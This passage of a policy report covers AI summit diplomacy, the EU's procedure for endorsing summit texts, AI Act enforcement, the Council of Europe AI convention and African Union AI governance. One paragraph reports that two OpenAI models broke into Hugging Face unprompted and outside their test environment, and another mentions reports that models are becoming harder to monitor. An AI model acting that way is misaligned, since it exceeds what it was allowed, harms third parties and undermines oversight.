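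But a wider summit did not have to drop safety. India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which both deal with severe risks. In New Delhi, 15 research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere launched a Global South Network for Trustworthy AI to carry out safety research suited to developing countries. So the demand for a text without the word "safety" probably did not come mainly from the Global South. The American government is a more likely source, given its statements since Paris, although India also wanted to discuss practical uses instead of frontier risks. The Council's drafts do not record who asked for what.

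By this time the declaration was also only a small part of the event. Around 600,000 people attended, and more than 300 exhibitors showed their products at an expo. Some participants told Fortune that the summit felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting, and Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* made a similar point. Vaishnaw said he expected over $200 billion of investment in India within two years. That looks optimistic, because the two largest pledges were $110 billion from Reliance Industries over seven years and $100 billion from the Adani Group by 2035. Both companies did name a sum and a date, which the 90 governments had not done.

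## How the European Union endorses a summit text, and what its own law adds

The EU has endorsed a text at each of the four summits. The 27 member governments have to agree before the European Commission can endorse a text on the Union's behalf, even though these texts have no legal force.

This requirement goes back to a court case. In 2013 the Commission signed a non-binding memorandum with Switzerland without first getting approval from the Council of the EU, where the member governments meet. The Council sued, and in 2016 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision, ruling that signing such a text was a policy choice for the Council. In December 2017 the Council, the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service agreed on a procedure for what they call non-binding instruments, meaning international texts that carry political but no legal weight.

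### From a Commission note to a written vote

The Council of the European Union recorded how the procedure worked for the Paris Statement. On 19 November 2024, twelve weeks before the summit, the Commission told the Council in a note that it intended to take part and to endorse the resulting statements as non-binding instruments. On 2 December the ministers for employment and social policy authorised the Commission to negotiate. They could do so because the Council is legally a single body, and whichever ministers meet next can approve an item on its behalf.

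The Commission then took drafts to three January meetings of the Council's working party on telecommunications. National officials could comment there or in writing, and the final version of 4 February took their comments into account.

The governments voted in writing, without another meeting of ministers. According to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025), the vote opened on 5 February and, after officials extended it twice, closed at 19:09 on 6 February with every government in favour. The summit began four days later.

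Italy voted yes but added a statement reserving the right to decide later whether to join the Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, because there were "not enough details about it available to date". This let Italy record its doubts without holding up the other 26 governments over one initiative. The complaint was fair, because the Paris text said little about the platform, and Italy did not become one of its founders.

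However, the Statement's paragraph on global governance became weaker after 7 February, when the vote was already over.

For New Delhi, the whole process took about five weeks, compared with eleven for Paris. The Council of the EU's *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions* (2026) is dated 15 January 2026, and the working party took it up a week later. Approval of the text itself, the second step, began on 12 February. The ambassadors' agenda for 18 February, the day before leaders met, included the decision to have the member states vote in writing, according to the Council of the EU.

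Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration for the Union. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) described the endorsement as reaffirming a commitment to "strengthening global AI governance", although the word "governance" does not appear in the declaration.

### Why the EU and its members both endorse

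All 27 member states also endorsed the Paris and New Delhi texts in their own names. Only six (France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain) had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, so the Commission's endorsement was the only one that covered the other 21.

The EU and its member states both endorse summit texts partly because the Commission cannot deliver everything in them. The member states have kept most of their powers over schools, health services and national security, and they control their own budgets. France's €100 million for Current AI, for instance, was French rather than EU money. The law also allows both to endorse. Member states generally cannot make their own treaties in a field the EU has taken over, but a declaration creates no legal duty, so it does not raise the same problem. There is also a political reason, since a president or prime minister who has travelled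 to a summit will usually want to appear on the list of endorsers.

Taking part both as a bloc and through its member states probably gives the EU more influence before a summit than at it. Nobody votes on a summit declaration, so 28 European names have no more formal weight than one. But the host wants many countries to endorse the text, and EU members made up 27 of the 57 that endorsed the Paris Statement. If the Europeans had found the draft unacceptable, France would have lost almost half of those countries. In New Delhi they were 27 of 90, so they had much less leverage.

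Agreeing a common position in advance also has a drawback, because the Commission has to keep 27 governments satisfied while it negotiates with everyone else. Having many names on the list did not secure strong wording. In New Delhi the EU, which has one of the world's most detailed AI laws, endorsed a declaration that does not mention regulation.

The EU speaks differently at the United Nations than at the AI summits. At the UN Global Dialogue in July 2026, Commission official Roberto Viola gave a single statement "on behalf of the European Union and its Member States", according to the EU diplomatic service's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (EEAS, 2026).

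### The AI Act's duties for the most capable models

The summits have produced no rules that a regulator or court could enforce, but the EU's AI Act does contain such rules. Those on general-purpose models are closest to the summits' original subject. Every provider of such a model must document how it works, give information to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

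Some general-purpose models also count as posing "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause harm on a large scale across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> basic calculations, though a provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate smaller models. Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must:

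- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The list includes both dangers that ministers singled out at Seoul.

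### The code of practice and who accepted it

Article 55 does not explain how much testing is enough or what a good risk assessment looks like. Independent experts wrote a code of practice to fill in the details, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

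A company must comply with the Act whether or not it signs the voluntary code. If it signs, it can use the code to show that it complies. Otherwise it has to show this in some other way.

By August 2025, eight of the sixteen companies that made the original Seoul Commitments had signed the whole code: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

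Meta stayed in contact with the regulator after its refusal. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) quotes the company as promising to work with the AI Office on an approach to compliance that is "practical, interoperable and genuinely useful". That statement concerned the Act's separate transparency rules, which require providers to make AI-generated content detectable. Those rules have their own code of practice, which more than 180 organisations had signed by August 2026.

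### What the AI Office can do

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a provider to correct a problem or reduce a risk. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026).

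For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum fine would be €3 billion, against $1 million under California's law. The AI Office can also restrict a model's access to the European market, wherever its provider is based (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company that depends on European customers, losing the market could be a bigger threat than the fine.

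On 24 August, three weeks after gaining these powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler had found the office "very cooperative" during the year before enforcement began.

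By November the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic had become more pointed. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, which the Future of Life Institute publishes, the Commission asked how many safety incidents the companies had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These requests are an early stage of enforcement. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, campaigners and researchers urged the Commission to follow them up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

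In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face without being told to, outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). The duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year by then, but the AI Office could not yet penalise anyone for breaching it. It is also unclear how a law about models on the European market applies to one that a company is still testing.

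The AI Office may not have enough staff for the job. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Pour Demain, a think tank that also helped organise the open letter, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, who may be the most likely to reveal incidents their employers have not reported.

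### What the EU delayed and what it added

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to amend the AI Act. Parliament approved the amended text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026)). The law came into force on 27 July, six days before the AI Office gained its powers.

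The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) mainly delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in education, migration or biometric identification. These are mostly products for a particular purpose and are a separate category from general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to the regulation's recitals, technical standards were late, and so were the national bodies needed to apply the rules, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

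By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, according to 高.

The timetable in December 2026 looks like this:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's powers over those providers; rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI |
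| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | End of the extra time for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products, originally due in August 2027 |

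The omnibus also weakened a rule on training. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently, and now they only have to take measures that support this. But the omnibus also added the ban on sexual images and made the AI Office responsible for more systems, including those built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

The omnibus did not delay the duties for general-purpose models or the powers to enforce them. It is therefore good evidence that the EU is softening its AI law as a whole, but much weaker evidence that the EU is softening its rules for frontier AI.

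### Whether EU law turns the Seoul promises into duties

Supporters of the AI Act can argue that it turns the promises companies made at Seoul into legal obligations in Europe, but this is truer of some Seoul Commitments than of others.

| Seoul promise | Duty in the AI Act | What the code adds for companies that signed |
|---|---|---|
| Assess a model's risks (paragraph I) | Evaluate the model and assess its systemic risks | Detailed steps, including outside evaluators in many cases |
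| Publish a safety framework | No duty to publish one | Write a framework and give it to the AI Office; publish a summary only where this is needed to deal with systemic risks |
| Do not develop or release a model if its risks cannot be kept within limits (paragraph IV) | Reduce systemic risks; the AI Office can restrict or withdraw a model | Go ahead only if the company finds the risks acceptable |

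The promise to assess risks has become a legal duty. A provider that fails to assess them can be fined, and the AI Office can examine the model directly instead of relying on the company's account.

The change to the promise to publish a framework is less welcome. At Seoul, companies made the promise to the public, so outsiders could check who had kept it. Under the code, companies report mainly to the AI Office. This gives one regulator more information, but journalists and non-EU officials may see only a summary, or nothing at all, as with Mistral.

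The promise to stop is only partly in EU law. The Act does not require a provider to abandon a dangerous model, and under the code the company still decides which risks are acceptable. But it must explain that decision to an authority that can disagree and take the model off the market. Anthropic signed the code, so the code's rule still applied to it after it removed the commitment to pause from its own policy in February 2026.

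The EU was already making its own rules when the summits began, and it did not pass the Act because of them. The Council gave its final approval on 21 May 2024, after three years of work on the law and on the same day that the companies announced the Seoul Commitments. The summits may have had more effect on the code, whose drafting began a few months after Seoul and which uses the same basic idea of a company framework with defined levels of risk. The EU's rules now overlap with promises that many of the same companies made elsewhere.

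### The Dublin meeting and the EU's priorities

A law that only the EU enforces has limited reach. The Act covers models that companies offer in Europe, but a company could keep a model out of the EU and sell it everywhere else. The AI Office does not have to share what it learns with governments outside the EU. The United States is also hostile to foreign rules for its technology companies, as Vance made plain in Paris, so a large fine on an American company would probably lead to a trade dispute.

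European leaders have become keener on reducing regulation. After a meeting in February 2026, European Council President António Costa reported "unanimous agreement" to continue simplifying EU law, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026). By then the Commission had proposed ten packages of amendments.

On 13 November 2026 the 27 leaders met in Dublin for what Costa called their first dedicated discussion of AI. The outside speakers were Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 and has since warned about the dangers of AI. The first half of the discussion was about competitiveness and reducing Europe's dependence on foreign technology. The second was about risks, security and how the EU could contribute to international cooperation, as *Europe's AI Future and Security Challenges Take Center Stage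 at Dublin Summit* (Carolan, 2026) set out beforehand.

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe planned seven "gigafactories", very large data centres for developing AI models, and expected to mobilise about €30 billion for them. She estimated that Europe's wider ambitions for technological independence would need at least €500 billion, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). On governance, Costa stressed supervision and international cooperation, and said that leaders would return to AI in February 2027.

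Leaders were therefore much more specific about investment than about safety, but the spending plans were not firm either. An argument between member states over the EU's next long-term budget had held up the gigafactories for months, according to *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The meeting was also informal and could not have changed the AI Act. The Irish Presidency's *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government* describes the format as supporting "open political discussion". The Dublin meeting is useful evidence of what the leaders care about most. The greater danger for the Act is that they will leave the AI Office short of staff or political support when it first confronts a large company, rather than that they will repeal the rules for frontier AI.

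The Commission appears to want more than European rules. After the American midterm elections in November 2026, in which the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, it renewed its push for a global agreement on AI, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Virkkunen said that Brussels was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the UN, but did not list the AI summits.

### A binding treaty outside the EU

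The Council of Europe has already written a binding international treaty on AI. The Council is separate from the EU, has 46 member countries, and is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. It adopted the treaty, called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit, and opened it for signature that September.

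The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were among those that signed on the first day. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in 2025. The treaty would bind its signatories to protect human rights and democracy when AI is used. Five months after signing it, the United States and Britain refused to endorse a non-binding Paris text. The United States had changed presidents in between.

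The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it, and it had not entered into force by the end of 2025. The United States looks unlikely to ratify it, since that would normally require the approval of two thirds of the Senate.

The EU signed for all 27 of its members, none of which had signed separately by then. At the summits, by contrast, every member adds its own name to a text that binds nobody. Signing as a bloc may also delay the treaty, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe and its ratification would not count towards the three required from members. Those three would probably have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine or Britain.

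Even in force, the convention would do little about frontier AI. Governments that ratify it must ensure that their own use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and that people can challenge decisions that seriously affect them. For private companies, each government can either apply the convention's rules directly or deal with the risks in some other way. The convention does not cover national defence, and governments do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security. It sets no limit on what a model can do and creates no body to test models. The parties would report on their progress to a conference of all the parties, which is more checking than any summit declaration provides.

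Countries outside Europe can join the convention, but not all on the same terms. Eleven states that are not members of the Council of Europe, including Argentina, Australia, Mexico and Peru, took part in the negotiations and could sign from the start. None of the eleven was African, so an African government that wants to join has to wait until the convention is in force and then receive an invitation.

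## The African Union: a continental strategy, one endorsement and an absence

The African Union has endorsed one summit text, the Paris Statement of February 2025. It endorsed nothing at Bletchley or Seoul and was not among the endorsers in New Delhi a year after Paris, while the EU endorsed a text at all four summits.

African governments have taken part separately from the African Union, in growing numbers. For Seoul, the table counts endorsements of the Ministerial Statement, because no African country endorsed the leaders' declaration.

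| Summit | African countries that endorsed | Out of | African Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | 28 countries | No |
| Seoul, 2024 | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | 27 countries | No |
| Paris, 2025 | Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa | 57 countries | Yes, through the AU Commission |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles, Tanzania | 90 countries | No |

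The number of African countries endorsing a summit text quadrupled between Bletchley and New Delhi, but the total number of endorsers grew almost as fast. African countries' share therefore rose only from 11% to 13%, although they make up 28% of the UN's members. Kenya and Rwanda are the only African countries to have endorsed a text at all four summits.

The AU Commission's absence from New Delhi has no obvious explanation. The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs includes only two organisations, the EU and the farming fund IFAD, compared with 15 in Paris, so India may have made less effort to sign up organisations. The AU Commission also had less to gain, because the New Delhi Declaration, unlike the Paris Statement, does not mention the AU's Continental AI Strategy.

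### How the AU reaches a position

Ministers from the AU's member states meet in an Executive Council, which ranks below the Assembly of heads of state. Both bodies try to decide by consensus and, if that fails, can decide by a two-thirds majority.

The AU's Executive Council endorsed the Continental AI Strategy in Accra, Ghana, on 18 and 19 July 2024, according to *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems* (2026), a study of AI regulation in Nigerian finance. The AU can also agree a common position for international negotiations, as it has on cyberspace. That position goes further than the EU's, according to a comparison on the Völkerrechtsblog, a German international law blog. Both Unions declared that human rights apply online, but the AU also raised problems that particularly affect African states.

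Summit drafts still change days before leaders meet, which leaves little time for this kind of work. The EU can act in time because its governments can vote in writing. In May 2025 they opened and closed a vote on a joint EU-AU communiqué on the same day, according to the Council of the European Union's *3rd EU-AU Foreign Affairs Ministerial Meeting* (2025).

It is unclear whether the AU's member states approved the Paris Statement before the AU Commission endorsed it. If they did, the endorsement still did not commit them to anything, since even an AU treaty binds only the states that ratify it. Seven of the AU's 55 member states endorsed the Statement themselves. By contrast, the European Commission endorses a text only after all 27 EU governments have voted for it.

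### The Continental AI Strategy

The Continental AI Strategy is meant to promote social and economic development. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes its five areas:

- getting more benefit from AI for development, in public services and in business
- building up infrastructure, skills and research
- reducing risks, in line with human rights and African cultural values
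- cooperation between government and industry
- regional and international cooperation

This agenda is much broader than Bletchley's. The AU also sorts risks differently, by the harm they could do to African societies, and includes electronic waste, carbon emissions and the threat data centres pose to water supplies.

The AU recommends, for instance, that member states review their standards for buying AI. This is a sensible place to start, because even in a country with no AI law, a health ministry can refuse to pay for a diagnostic tool until the seller shows that it works on local patients.

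In the Strategy's first phase, from 2025 to 2026, governments are supposed to create their own AI governance frameworks, and an African AI readiness index is meant to track their progress. The Strategy is therefore more specific than most summit texts about who should act and by when. But *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems* finds very little money for AI in national budgets and no mechanism to compel governments to act.

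The first phase ends in December 2026, and many governments have probably missed that deadline. As of 2025, at least twelve African countries had adopted national AI strategies, but only three had fully developed policy frameworks, according to *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (2025). *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* gives about 13 countries, but its figure comes from a 2024 source and includes drafts. The total is probably higher now, because more governments have been writing strategies since. Covering all 55 members, though, would take more than four times the 2025 count, and *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa*, a mapping by Okolo, Abiero and Musoni published in November 2026, still describes progress as uneven.

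A published strategy may also change little. *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa*, based on a survey in several countries, finds that practitioners and students often know little about the policies their own governments have adopted. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) urges legislators to turn the strategies into properly funded plans.

Counting AI strategies makes African governments look less prepared than they are. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) finds that AI legislation is lagging but that many countries have worked hard on data protection and cybersecurity laws. A regulator could use such a law against a company that trained a model on patients' records without permission, but only if it had the staff to investigate. The Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* (2026), a brief from an American think tank, treats weak institutions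 in Kenya and Ethiopia as typical of the continent and recommends national bodies to oversee AI.

### A treaty that took nine years

The AU has already tried to make binding rules for digital technology through the Malabo Convention, a treaty on cybersecurity, electronic transactions and personal data. Officials drafted it in 2011, according to Chatham House's *The AU took important action on cybersecurity at its 2024 summit* (2024), and the Assembly adopted it in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, on 27 June 2014.

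The treaty needed 15 ratifications to take effect. Senegal ratified it first, in August 2016, and Mauritania deposited the fifteenth ratification in May 2023 (African Union status list, 2024). The treaty took effect on 8 June 2023 (Council of Europe, *Data protection as an enabler for international cooperation on cybercrime*, 2025), almost nine years after its adoption. According to EU Cyber Direct's *Africa's Cybersecurity Treaty Enters into Force*, none of the continent's most powerful states, including Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, had ratified it by then.

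By July 2024, 16 countries had ratified the treaty. The total was still less than a third of the continent's countries in October 2025, according to Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025). The Youth Democracy Cohort, which campaigns for ratification, counts 20 for 2026 but does not name the countries. Even if that is right, most AU members have not ratified the treaty twelve years after they adopted it.

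In Kenya, for example, the cabinet approved the treaty in 2025, but the National Assembly had still not approved it by September 2026. According to *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya* (Naliaka, 2026), one reason is a common belief that Kenya's own laws are more modern. This belief has some basis, since the treaty's text dates from 2011 and contains no rules on AI. Supporters reply that Kenya could propose amendments if it joined.

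Endorsing a declaration commits a government to far less than ratifying a treaty does. Of the twelve African countries that endorsed the New Delhi text, only Mauritius, Mozambique, Rwanda and Senegal had ratified the Malabo Convention by July 2024. Seven of the other eight had not signed it.

Ratification can be faster. The agreement that created the African Continental Free Trade Area took effect in May 2019, fourteen months after governments first signed it. They probably saw a clearer benefit in trade than in common rules on data. A binding African treaty on AI could move at either pace, but without strong interest from the larger states it might well take effect after the models it was written for had gone out of use.

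### What came of the promises made in Kigali

In April 2025, two months after the Paris summit, Rwanda hosted almost 2,000 delegates at the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali. The Paris Statement had mentioned this summit as an opportunity for follow-up, but it was not part of the summit series. Brookings' *AI is not Africa's savior* reports that many observers saw the Kigali summit as the first major international forum to represent African perspectives comprehensively.

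On 4 April ministers and officials signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists as signatories 52 countries, the African Union and Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments that also includes companies and other partners. The only AU members not listed are the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic. More than four times as many African countries endorsed the Kigali text as the New Delhi one.

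The wording is also firmer than in New Delhi, where governments mostly wrote that they "take note". In Kigali they repeatedly wrote "we shall". They promised regional data centres, open datasets in fields such as health and farming, AI education for young people at all levels and an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI. But they set no dates and, for most of the promises, did not say who would carry them out.

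This is a particular problem for the largest promise, that "a $60 billion Africa AI Fund will be established" with public, private and philanthropic money. The signatories did not specify who would set up the fund or how much each would contribute. The sum is twenty times the global fund that Guterres called for in New Delhi and about 150 times what Current AI has received in pledges. In The New Times' *What the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence means*, Crystal Rugege, whose policy centre co-hosted the summit, more cautiously described the fund as an ambition.

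There is no clear sign that the fund existed by late 2026. In November, Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the African Development Bank, proposed a separate $10 billion fund to anchor a wider $50 billion effort (Whitehead, 2026, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund*). Someone may already have set up the Kigali fund, but Adesina would have had less reason to make his proposal if $60 billion were already available.

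The signatories also endorsed the Africa AI Council, which comes under a Smart Africa committee that the AU Commission and the ITU co-chair. Smart Africa's board formally set up the council in November 2025, after a call for nominations that drew more than 400 applications, according to a press release carried by allAfrica, *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025).

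Seven of its 15 members are government ministers, from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. The other eight come from outside government, and four of them work for Google, Microsoft, Orange and the Gates Foundation. They know the industry and its funders well, but some of them will advise governments on rules that affect their employers.

The Council first met in person in Barcelona, alongside a trade fair for the mobile industry. Wolfenden (2026), in *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting*, reported progress on coordinating policy and building skills but named no specific decision. By December 2026 the Council had working groups on infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance. On 1 December Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched an "AI Leaders Collective" to help these groups solve specific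 problems through short projects. The organisers have not given dates for the first projects, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026).

None of the six groups is specifically about safety. Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* had recommended that the Council convene a temporary safety group and then establish a permanent regional task force. The governance group could still work on safety.

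The Council was easier to set up than the fund. Smart Africa was clearly responsible for the Council and could create it cheaply by choosing 15 people. The fund needed many governments and investors to pay in, and nobody was responsible for asking them. The Council can only make recommendations, however, and it is not yet clear whether these have led any government to change a policy.

### African representation in New Delhi

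African participation was a test of the first summit in the Global South, and Lillian Nalwoga of CIPESA, an African internet policy organisation, thinks the summit failed it. She reports that only two African heads of state attended, those of Mauritius and Seychelles, along with ministers from Rwanda, Kenya, Egypt and Togo.

She also complains that only 11 African countries endorsed the declaration. The correct number is 12, but the difference hardly affects her point. A country could evidently endorse the declaration with very little involvement in the summit, since by her account of who attended, seven of the twelve sent neither a head of state nor a minister. Togo sent a minister but did not endorse it.

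Nalwoga suggests that the number may have been low because the organisers did not consult African governments enough, or because the agenda did not match their priorities. The second reason is hard to believe, because India's programme of skills, access and local uses of AI was much closer to the AU's Strategy than the Bletchley agenda had been, and Rwanda co-chaired the working group on human capital. Cost may be a better explanation. Nalwoga lists limited money for attending international meetings among Africa's difficulties, along with poor coordination between governments, companies and civil society.

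African start-ups showed their products at the summit. But according to Nalwoga, the organisers largely sidelined the continent's academics, campaigners and business leaders, who might have known best which official projects would work in Africa.

*The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*, by the South African research group Research ICT Africa, welcomes the wider range of countries endorsing the declaration but calls their commitments "minimal and operationally thin". The group regrets that the summit produced no new coalition of middle-sized powers, like the one on sustainability in Paris. It also credits the endorsers with adopting frameworks for "sovereign AI", but the declaration contains no such promise.

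The group wants governments to keep addressing safety, but it objects that international discussions concentrate on frontier models and neglect harms already common in its region, such as AI-enabled hate campaigns, discrimination and damage to elections. The New Delhi Declaration covers neither these harms nor those from frontier models, which was a loss for the Bletchley agenda's supporters and its African critics.

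### Whether the AU can influence rules by acting early

The AU could have more influence than its record at the summits suggests. *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?* (Spiniello, 2026) starts from the legal scholar Anu Bradford's idea that three powers dominate digital technology: the United States through its companies, China through its state and industry, and the EU through its regulations. Other countries, in this view, mostly receive rules, platforms and equipment from elsewhere. Spiniello thinks this view overlooks other places where priorities for AI can take shape.

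She argues that African states can use the AU to agree on shared priorities and coordinate their positions before international negotiations reach their final stages. Her main example is the Continental AI Strategy, which she reads together with the Malabo Convention and the AU's policies on data and freedom of expression. The New Delhi summit is evidence for her point about timing, because a government that raised its objections at the summit itself was too late to change the text.

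Two recent negotiations on other subjects also support her view. Musoni and Mabika write in *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules* that South Africa and the AU persuaded the G20 to include the African principle of ubuntu, often translated as "I am because we are", in its leaders' declaration. Algeria chaired the committee that drafted the UN's convention on cybercrime, and Chatham House finds that the convention particularly favours African priorities such as technical assistance.

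In both cases, though, an African country held the chair, which may have mattered as much as any common position. The host of an AI summit prepares the text, and no African country has hosted one.

Money, computing power and trained staff may well matter more than good timing. Bômont and Marangio (2026), in *Africa's Digital Edge*, note that Africa has a fifth of the world's people but generates less than 1% of the world's data, and that 36% of Africans had internet access in 2025, compared with 74% of people worldwide. Three American operating systems held 94% of the African market in 2024. A government that runs its public services on a foreign company's cloud has little bargaining power with that company, whatever an international declaration recommends.

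Spiniello accepts much of this. She writes that laws gain influence abroad through material relationships, such as access to a valuable market or dependence on a supplier. Her argument is strongest for the wording of international texts, which a group of 55 governments could affect without spending much. It is weaker for what happens after those texts are agreed, when data centres and inspectors need funding.

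At the summits, the AU has not yet made full use of even the easier kind of influence. In New Delhi, 43 of its members and its Commission did not endorse the text. They did not publicly present this as a protest, and there is no evidence that they jointly asked for stronger wording.

### What the two Unions have agreed about AI

The AU and EU have held talks on AI outside the summit series. In May 2025 their foreign ministers agreed to jointly promote "human-centric" AI, digital governance frameworks and a secure data market in Africa, according to ENA's *AU-EU Ministerial Meeting Reaffirms Commitments to Peace, Sustainable Dev't and Inclusive Multilateralism*. Musoni and Mabika, who work on digital policy in Africa and Europe, were encouraged by an accompanying commitment to align the two sides' AI governance frameworks.

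At the AU-EU summit in Luanda, Angola, on 24 and 25 November 2025, leaders pledged to promote responsible use of AI and to narrow the digital divide, particularly between men and women, according to Kwinika (2025), in *AI with Integrity, insights from the AU-EU Summit*. They also supported trustworthy AI that respects intellectual property. But Musoni and Mabika found the declaration "weak and largely aspirational", with no plan for working together on AI governance and no mention of biased algorithms, lost jobs or exploitative uses of data.

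The Luanda declaration also does not mention the AU's main frameworks on AI and data. The AU negotiated this text directly with the EU, yet its own policy got less recognition there than in the Paris Statement nine months earlier.

The two Unions continued their talks with an event on AI in science on 26 October 2026, and members of their security councils opened an annual retreat in Addis Ababa on 5 November. One of the retreat's four topics was AI governance in relation to peace and security, according to allAfrica's *AI, Terrorism Top AU-EU Security Talks in Addis Ababa* (2026). The summits have mostly avoided this subject. The Stimson Center wants the AU to go further and take part in the UN's discussions on lethal weapons.

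More of the practical work has involved individual countries and companies. In March 2026 Kenya became the first African country to open a "Digital Dialogue" with the EU, which includes plans to connect Kenyan companies and researchers with Europe's AI computing centres. In June African AI developers signed seven partnerships with Italian and other European companies in Bologna (Whitehead, 2026, *Seven African-European AI Partnerships Signed in Bologna*). Such agreements are quicker to reach than one among 82 governments, but they help the countries that are already ahead. Bômont and Marangio find that benefits for the wider region have been slow to appear.

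### Whether Europe supports African rules or exports its own

African governments often make digital rules that resemble Europe's. The research group Pollicy (2025) attributes this partly to the "Brussels effect", in which companies and governments elsewhere adopt EU rules because the European market is too valuable to ignore. An AI company in Nairobi that wants customers in Germany has to follow the AI Act, and may prefer Kenya to have similar rules so that it doesn't face two different sets of rules.

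The AU has resisted this idea. Its policy documents consistently reject imported ethics and regulatory "mimicry", according to the Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at Cambridge. A Kenyan report on cooperation with Europe raises the same concern, as Vellum's *The AI Scramble* explains, that African states might only carry out rules written elsewhere instead of helping to write them.

Musoni and Mabika object that some European companies operating in Africa have put compliance with the EU's data protection law ahead of local law. They want African governments to adapt the parts of European law that suit them, and the EU and AU to write a joint framework that also draws on the AU's data policy. They think the EU's decision to delay large parts of the AI Act has made it less useful as a model.

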